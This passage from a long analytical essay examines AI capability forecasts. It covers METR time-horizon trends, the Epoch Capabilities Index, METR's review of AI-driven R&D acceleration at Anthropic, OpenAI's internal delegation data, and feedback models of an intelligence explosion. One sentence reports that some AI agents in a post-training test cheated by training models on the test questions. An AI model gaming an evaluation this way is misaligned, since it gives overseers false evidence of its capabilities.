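In November 2026 METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgment, which affects how well the test tasks represent real jobs.

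### From a working week to a working year

Suppose that the best model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a working week, and that AGI needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, a working year. The horizon would have to grow 50-fold, which is about 5.6 doublings (log₂(50) ≈ 5.6). At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 20 months, or from November 2026 to the summer of 2028. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, it would take about 40 months, until early 2030.

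A success rate of 50% is low for most purposes, though. The next table, calculated from the logistic curve with a β of 0.6, shows how the wait grows as the required success rate rises.

| Success rate required | Horizon today | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 80% | 8 hours | 8.0 | 29 months | 56 months |
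| 99% | 12 minutes | 13.3 | 48 months | 93 months |

The last row extends the curve far beyond what the data can support, so it is only a rough guide. Still, raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% delays the date by more than two years at the fast pace and by four and a half at the slow one. How much reliability a job needs depends on how easily someone can catch the errors. Programming needs less than surgery because a programmer can test the AI's code and try again.

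The forecast date also depends on the choice of 2,000 hours as the threshold. Kwa and colleagues used a working month of 167 hours as their long-range milestone, and in 2025 expected AI to reach it between late 2028 and early 2031 if the trend held. A month is two doublings from a 40-hour horizon, so at the fast pace AI would reach it in mid-2027. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, also considers a threshold of 125 years, which the post associates with the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 250,000 hours, or 12.6 doublings from 40 hours, which would take nearly four years at the fast pace and more than seven at the slow one.

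Nobody has shown that reaching any of these lengths would amount to AGI. An employee's year usually consists of hundreds of small tasks, linked by what the person remembers and has learned. An AI with good enough memory might do the job with a horizon of a few days. An AI without that memory might not be able to replace an office manager, even with a 2,000-hour horizon in software.

### How solid are the measurements?

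The data are weakest for the longest tasks. In the January 2026 version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. This weakness is visible in the result for Claude Opus 4.6. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra, who now works at METR, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at the recent pace.

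Small choices in the analysis also start to matter when few tasks are hard enough to separate the best models. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

William Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned a more basic assumption of METR's curve, that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and estimated from the data how difficulty depends on length. Length predicts difficulty well over the whole range, from seconds to about 30 hours, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for an AI than one that takes a few minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a modest improvement, but need a much larger one to go from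 30 minutes to 5 hours.

This changes the history more than the forecast. The flat stretch mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era, and for the strongest models the new method gives nearly the same curves as the old one. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that nobody knows how difficulty depends on task length beyond 30 hours. If difficulty rises little between week-long and year-long tasks, AI will get through that range quickly, but if it rises steeply, progress will take longer than the trend implies.

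In November 2026, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler tested how much errors in the human times could matter, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR averages the times of successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. Allowing for uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

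The doubling time matters more for a forecast. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so if every horizon were wrong by that much, the date in the example above would move by about four months at the fast pace. An error that grew with task length would affect the forecast more. For instance, METR may have had stronger professionals on the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

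The shape of the curve matters even more. Jonas Moss fitted four kinds of trend to METR's data as of February 2026: a plain exponential, two that allowed growth to accelerate, and one that levelled off. All four fitted about equally well. On average, the exponential reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 and a 125-year horizon in July 2032. The faster of the accelerating curves reached them in November 2027 and December 2029. The curve that levelled off almost never reached even one month. Forecasters therefore have to choose between these curves on grounds other than fit, such as whether they expect AI to speed up AI research or money to run out.

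Moss also thought METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because some tasks are far harder than their length suggests and pull the average success rate down. But a statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model had given 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. If Moss is right, the 80% row of the table needs another 3.3 doublings, which would take 12 months at the fast pace.

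### Is there a true scale of capability?

Lewis (2026) makes a more philosophical objection in *General capability*. A claim that AI is improving exponentially, or slowing down, needs a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that AI has no such scale. If ability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) would be bigger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anybody believes. On a logarithmic scale, the same data form a fairly straight line, and no fact about intelligence determines which scale to use.

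The objection is strong against claims about how much better AI has become, but weaker against forecasts of when AI will reach some level, because these need only the order of the levels and a reliable trend. A forecaster who knew that AGI required a 2,000-hour horizon could predict its date from the trend without knowing whether 2,000 hours means twice the capability of 1,000. But no forecaster knows what horizon AGI requires, and stating the threshold in hours makes it falsely seem as well defined as the measurements.

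### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, including ones outside software. It estimates each model's ability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability, so that the gap between ability and difficulty predicts a model's score. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. Bogaart and colleagues described this as above the earlier trend for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

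Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the pace of progress had changed by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checking how well each predicted later ones. On the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests, two separate straight lines fit best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate of growth remains uncertain. A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to write working code, with no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on similar tasks. Its data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

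These measures support each other less than their number suggests. Three of them rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and companies train their models intensively on such problems. Lewis adds that people design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon could partly reflect a change in the tests.

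The number of accelerations is also disputed. In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a LessWrong thread begun in 2024) that the ECI slope for OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, while the slope for Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the two doublings do not compound into a fourfold increase in how fast the best models improve. On this reading, Anthropic was late to adopt the training methods that had already sped up OpenAI. Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), follows METR in attributing most of Anthropic's current pace to AI's own contribution to research. If nostalgebraist is right, the 2025 speedup is a single step and gives no reason to expect another.

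### What could bend the trend?

Money is the most obvious limit. If companies keep multiplying the capacity they add by 2.5 each year, in four years they will add 39 times as much as they do now. Even if computing power became 30% cheaper every year, annual spending would have to rise about ninefold. *METR Time Horizons* puts the cost of further growth after 2030 in the trillions of dollars. Aschenbrenner made a similar point in 2024 and concluded that AGI would probably either come within the decade or take much longer. Revenue could ease this limit, since investors will pay for more chips as long as the last ones made money.

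In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI judged power and chips to be the tightest physical constraints, but still thought that by 2030 a company could train a model with 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4. Since then companies have also got more out of their hardware. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A chip shortage therefore slows the use of AI less than the number of chips suggests, though it may still hold back the training of larger models.

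Data is mainly a limit on the older way of training, in which models learn to predict human-written text. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public stock of such text between 2026 and 2032. Reasoning models rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. This requires problems with checkable answers, which are plentiful in programming but scarce in management and law.

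Growth in reinforcement learning may also have to slow. Companies could expand it very quickly while it used only a small part of their computing power, but once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, with a return to seven-month doublings. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, but the forecast runs to the end of 2027.

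A slowdown would leave the earlier gains in place. After two years, horizons that double every 3.5 months are about ten times longer than horizons that double every seven months from the same starting point. If the 3.6-month pace lasts one more year and then falls back to seven months, a 40-hour horizon still grows to 2,000 hours in about 28 months, compared with 20 months if the pace holds. A limit that took effect only in 2030 would come too late to delay the 2,000-hour horizon, but it could delay AGI by years if AGI requires 99% reliability.

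## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

A shortage of money or chips would slow AI progress, but automated research could speed it up, because AI that helps to build better AI brings the next improvement sooner. The shortest timelines depend on this. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that models in early 2028 would have time horizons of about six months, which would probably be enough to make AI companies' research about twice as fast. It expected progress to accelerate from there, and AI to reach and pass human level in 2028 or 2029. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast as before. If METR is right, and AI is the main cause, the doubling came more than a year earlier than predicted.

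An intelligence explosion would mean more than one doubling. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. Whether that happens depends largely on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

### The feedback loop in numbers

Let L be research labour, human and artificial, and K the computing power available for experiments. A simple model combines them into research effort, E:

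E = L^a × K^(1−a)

The exponent a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour. If a is 1, effort depends only on labour, and adding chips for experiments makes no difference. If a is 0.5, doubling labour without adding chips raises effort by about 41%.

Let software quality be the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. Better software then means more research labour. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of software quality takes more effort than the last. Let r, the returns to research, be the number of times software quality doubles whenever the total effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed, the time each doubling takes, compared with the one before, is:

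2^(1/r − a)

Progress accelerates if this factor is below 1, which requires r to be greater than 1/a. Suppose that experiments don't hold research back (a = 1) and the first doubling takes 12 months. With r = 2, the next three doublings take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, so software becomes 16 times better in about two and a half years. The model then predicts infinitely many doublings within the first 41 months, so some limit outside the model must stop the process. With r = 0.5, the doublings take 12, 24, 48 and 96 months, and the 16-fold improvement takes 15 years.

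AI could still speed up AI progress a great deal even if r is below the threshold. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even if it never sets off further acceleration.

### Can experiments keep up?

The usual objection is that researchers must test their ideas, and tests need scarce chips. A team with ten times as many ideas but no more chips can't make ten times as many discoveries. In the model, this puts a well below 1. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a version by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which a is 0.55. That raises the threshold for r from 1 to about 1.8. With r = 2, each doubling then takes 97% as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only slightly. With r = 1.5, progress would accelerate if chips didn't limit experiments, but with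 a = 0.55 each doubling takes 8% longer than the last.

Some economists hold a stronger view, in which extra labour makes almost no difference unless computing power grows with it. Davidson replies that this view is ruled out because Anthropic has already become about twice as fast without faster growth in computing power. He still thinks chips could become a bottleneck later, because some algorithms may show their value only in very large training runs, and researchers without enough chips wouldn't find them. He now considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before, but thinks it "could go either way".

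### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has the best available evidence on what is happening inside an AI company. Anthropic invited the group to examine its data and interview its staff (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed records of benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR accepted free use of AI models but no payment. It did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

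The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that these models matter because the public ones alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. With the unreleased models included, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

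The true uncertainty is wider than that interval, which covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

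Anthropic's rise since late 2025 also looks larger because the baseline is a period when the company progressed rather slowly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best public scores to April 2024, when that baseline period had barely begun. This fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was late to make a change that had already sped up its rivals.

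METR also had other evidence, and most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help rivals go faster. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters more for the future than the 1.9 figure does, but outsiders can't check it.

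There are some reasons to trust METR's judgment. The result went against expectations: Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration. METR also criticised its host, Anthropic. Anthropic's public risk report in August put AI's effect on its research at "not yet by a factor of 2", but in the private version the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that it had already passed 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But one member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.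 METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

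### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI contributed a lot in late 2025. Its interviews give some support to both explanations. One researcher said people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not share a single view.

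The capability index can't show whether AI is speeding up AI research, because it measures how good the models are, not who improved them. Anthropic had already seen the trend bend upwards when it reported on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and it attributed the change to human research, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on that report. METR (2026) pointed out in July that capability trends also lag, since faster research doesn't show up in them until it has produced a better model.

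Tadepalli suggests that Anthropic's research may have accelerated partly because its researchers got more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth only in the computing power used for training. If AI makes researchers faster, their employer has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by four. With a = 0.55 and no extra chips, research effort rises by a factor of 2.1. If the company also quadruples its computing power for experiments, effort rises fourfold. Tadepalli estimates that, after allowing for such an increase, AI's labour explains less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. The argument depends on how many chips Anthropic moved to experiments. If it is right, it also weakens Davidson's reply to the economists, because Davidson assumes that only labour grew faster.

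This disagreement directly affects the forecasts. If 80% of a doubling comes from AI, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74), the figure Lifland and colleagues used when they moved their forecast to 2027. If only 50% does, AI alone makes progress about 1.4 times as fast. A company can't keep multiplying its supply of chips as easily as it can run better software, so a speedup that came largely from extra chips would be harder to repeat.

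### Why 90% of the code is not ten times the progress

Anthropic's staff report a much larger speedup than METR does. In informal Slack polls in October, their average answer was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is compatible with the company's overall progress being about twice as fast as before, because overall progress, individual speedup and the share of code that AI writes are different quantities.

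Suppose a researcher used to spend 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the other 24 choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. AI now writes 90% of the code, and the researcher writes the rest in 1.6 hours. If instructing the AI and checking its work take no time, the same work now takes 25.6 hours, and the researcher's uplift is 1.56. With a = 0.55 and no extra chips, software then improves 1.28 times as fast. Suppose better software used to supply half of all progress and larger training runs the other half. If larger training runs still contribute at the same rate, overall progress is only 14% faster.

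| Quantity | AI speeds up only coding | AI speeds up all research work tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 90% | 90% |
| Researcher's uplift | 1.56 | 10 |
| Pace of software progress | 1.28 times | 3.5 times |
| Pace of overall progress | 1.14 times | 2.3 times |

AI writes the same share of the code in both columns, so that share is a poor measure of the pace of progress. The amount of code can also be a poor measure. METR's Thomas Kwa, in a post giving his own opinion, discusses how the link between code output and researchers' productivity gains depends on how much other work limits them. If every piece of code in the example still required the same amount of other work, even instant coding could raise output by only two-thirds (40/24 ≈ 1.67). A much larger rise would mean that AI was also doing much of the other work, or that much of the extra code tested ideas that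 nobody would previously have spent a day on.

OpenAI measures effort instead. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every eight-hour day of human labour. This doesn't mean its researchers discover four times as much, because some of the agents' work may be worth little and tasks that are hard to automate take up a growing share of the researchers' time.

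Cotra works backwards from the twofold speedup. If training computation grows no faster than before, software has to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. If labour and experiments matter equally, that takes a four- to ninefold increase in labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she suggests that the uplift must by now be around tenfold.

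Her figure is close to the 12 that the staff reported, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. She derived her figure from METR's doubling and assumed that AI caused it, so her figure can't confirm the doubling or its cause. The staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging their own speedup.

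### Can AI do the research itself?

The feedback model assumes that AI does all the research. Anthropic has published a graph of how far AI has automated its research and development tasks over time. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. But the extrapolation holds only if the hardest tasks are automated as quickly as the easy ones were.

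Outside tests have been less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two strong papers that were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues preferred this test to submitting AI-written papers to conferences because reviewers there are overstretched and inconsistent, and nobody learns how many papers failed before one was accepted. The test covered only two questions, though, and the best models have improved since July.

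AI agents may keep improving quickly. In *ImportAI 449*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a test in which agents had to carry out the later stages of other models' training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% in September 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.2% some months later. Human teams scored 51.1%. Some agents cheated by training the models on the test questions.

These failures don't contradict METR's estimate. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". AI can double the pace of progress by carrying out people's ideas faster, but the people then become the limit. If choosing what to try accounts for 5% of the original work and only humans can do it well, their uplift can never exceed 20, however good AI becomes at everything else. Going from 10 to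 20 would raise research effort by a further 46% if a = 0.55, and then the gains from labour would stop. To avoid that limit, AI must develop what researchers call research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. When Lifland and colleagues adjust their model to fit METR's estimate, AI matches a median researcher's taste in September 2026 in the median run. Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that the agents they tested were well below that level.

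## Do test results carry over to real work?

Most AI tests miss other skills besides choosing which experiments to run. A test task has to be self-contained, so that every model starts with the same information, and a computer usually has to be able to mark the answer. Office work rarely meets these conditions. An analyst who has to find out why sales fell in Spain must guess what the manager wants to know, remember which of the company's figures are unreliable, and avoid annoying the Spanish customers. An AI might do well on tests of data analysis and still be little help with this task.

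### What METR's tasks leave out

Kwa and colleagues listed five ways their tasks differ from real work, and Witkin bases a critique on them in *Against the METR graph*. A computer can mark every task. The AI never has to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require it to use a limited resource efficiently, few penalize a single mistake, and the surroundings seldom change unless the AI changes them. Kwa and colleagues also scored the tasks for "messiness", and none of their models succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. But the newest models tested date from early 2025, and Kwa and colleagues found that success rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones.

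Witkin's more serious complaint is about the human completion times used to calculate every time horizon. METR recruited its programmers mainly through its staff's professional contacts, paid them by the hour with bonuses for speed, and had about three successful attempts per task. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the programmers spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR also gave some of the programmers problems from its own software, and its engineers solved the same problems 5 to 18 times faster.

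If all the human times were five times too long, a 40-hour horizon would be 8 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would then reach any given horizon about 8 months later than the trend implies, or 15 months later if the times were 18 times too long. But METR's engineers were faster partly because they already knew the software, which was new to both the AI and the people who took longer. The engineers' times are the right comparison for a company that wants to replace a long-serving engineer, while the longer times are right for one that would otherwise hire a contractor.

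Witkin also doubts that the error is the same for every task, because expertise may save more time on long tasks than on short ones. If so, the longest tasks are shorter than METR thinks, and the true trend is less steep. Most of METR's tasks came from a collection in which about a third have public solutions, so some models may also have memorised answers.

Automatic marking can make AI look better or worse than it is. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) links to research showing that software maintainers would reject many AI-written code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark. The tests check whether the code works, but maintainers also have to read it and maintain it. On the other hand, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Code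 that follows a task's instructions perfectly will still fail if the hidden tests require something the instructions never mention.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

A company can avoid some of these problems by recording what happens when its employees give AI their own work. OpenAI published such figures in *Research acceleration* (November 2026). Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

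Agents' success varied greatly with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. The headline of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

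OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise doesn't measure the agents' improvement alone. Such a change would raise the success rate if researchers had learned to choose tasks that suit agents, but lower it if they had come to trust agents with vaguer and harder tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found signs that individual users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, were becoming more ambitious. The share who delegated at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026.

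The figures also depend on who decides what counts as success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, used an AI system to classify outcomes and left out the uncertain ones. In that analysis, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A researcher may step in because the AI is failing, but also to add a fact that METR would have put in the instructions, or because the plan has changed.

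The September report also announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with a success rate of 35% on shorter tasks, because the definition allows for supervision and sets no minimum success rate. Reaching the goal is therefore little evidence that the system can work alone, and high-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' work.

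### Why a 46% success rate can be useful

Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher does the task from scratch after a failure, the average time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, a saving of almost 30%. If instructing and checking take an hour and a half, the average is 3.1 hours, and the researcher would be slightly faster without the agent.

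More generally, delegation saves time when p is greater than c/t, where p is the chance of success, c is the time spent on instructions and checking, and t is the time the task takes a person. This formula leaves out the harm from errors that the researcher doesn't notice, which might be trivial in a draft chart but ruinous in a payroll system. It also leaves out tasks on which a rare success makes up for many failures, such as Lewis's example of scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero could be transformative.

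OpenAI's researchers evidently find their agents useful. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher's daily use in October would have cost a customer $2,400, 62% more than in September. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers are hard to explain if the agents save no time.

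### Naam's ratios

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam tests the forecasts against data on work inside OpenAI and Google. He converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the time horizon it would be expected to show on METR's tasks, then compares this with the length of internal task at which the company's agents succeed 80% of the time. For models matched in this way, the projected horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

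Naam also estimates that the best model on 1 September had a projected 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. On those figures, the matched models' projected horizons would be between six and seven hours.

The last two rows of this table are a rough check, made by fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month. The fit uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of tasks in the two bands.

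| OpenAI's delegated research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four human hours, done without help | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight human hours, done without help | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October, 16 minutes, is close to Naam's 12. But it depends on extending the curve from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes, so it is sensitive to the curve's slope. The 50% horizon is much closer to the data. It grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third.

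Naam emphasises that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon at the 80% level grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The table's 80% row shows the same pattern. The 50% row comes from the same four percentages, but someone who looked only at that row would conclude that real work was following the benchmarks with a modest delay.

### Three objections to the ratios

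Naam discusses three objections to his comparison. The first is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure, since it wasn't designed to predict how long a task an AI can do. Converting an index score into hours also adds error, and because the horizon grows exponentially with the score, a small error in the score becomes a large one in the horizon. But the gap remains without the index. The original *AI 2027* scenario, which did not use it, gives even larger ratios of 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google. Even Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, probably had an 80% horizon of more than two hours on METR's tasks (a fifth of its 50% horizon). That is about 12 times OpenAI's internal figure for the autumn.

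Impossible tasks are a bigger problem. METR can drop a task that nobody could do, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist or find data that the company never kept. If 30% of delegated tasks are impossible, no AI can reach 80% success overall. Leaving those tasks out would raise October's success rates to 66% and 50%. The implied 80% horizon would then be about 78 minutes instead of 16, which would cut the ratio from 33 to about 7. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true share, and 30% may be too high, but even 15% would double the horizon.

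The 80% horizon is also hard to estimate precisely because it falls in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. If OpenAI's work has the same flat stretch, a slightly better agent could have a 30-minute horizon instead of a 10-minute one. The ratio would then fall by two-thirds, though the agent would be only slightly more useful.

The remaining objection, that Anthropic may be far ahead, can't explain the ratio of 33, because that ratio compares OpenAI's own models with OpenAI's own work. It might explain why the ratio rises to 133 when Naam uses the best model available anywhere. That increase is a factor of four, or two doublings, which is about seven months of progress at the recent pace. Anthropic's agents might also do better on real work than OpenAI's, but Anthropic has not published comparable data. Naam calls it irresponsible that Anthropic made METR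 redact its most compelling evidence while announcing that AI might soon double its pace of progress.

The objections could shrink Naam's ratios several-fold, though only an unlikely combination of them would close the gap completely. His figures are good evidence that current agents are much less reliable in the office than a benchmark horizon suggests. They are weaker evidence about the trend, because they cover only a few months and rely on a part of the curve where the data provide little information.

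### Tasks that need judgment

In its November 2026 update, METR tried to measure directly some of what its older tasks left out by including tasks on which success is partly a matter of opinion. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

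Designing a good test requires an idea of what future models will be able to do, how they might cheat and how the results would be useful. The task is close to METR's own work, so its staff were demanding judges. A score of zero can hide progress, because an almost useful design scores the same as a hopeless one. METR would need to repeat the task with later models, or give partial credit, to find out how fast AI is improving at it.

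Other METR evaluations point to the same weakness. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents finishing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, where progress was easy to check, such as finding security flaws or making a program faster. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgment. That month METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5, which solved some software tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) found the later Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better at tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

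One plausible reason test results may not carry over to real work is that reinforcement learning needs checkable answers, and it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that people who cite such tasks confuse AI being worse at them with AI not improving at them. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that skills learned on checkable problems carry over to them. He accepts that AI may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing.

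If Todd is right, weak judgment delays AGI by a couple of years and then stops mattering. But he says research taste may be an exception, and the shortest timelines depend on AI acquiring it soon. A two-year lag in research taste would delay an intelligence explosion by about two years, regardless of progress on other tasks.

### METR's trials with programmers

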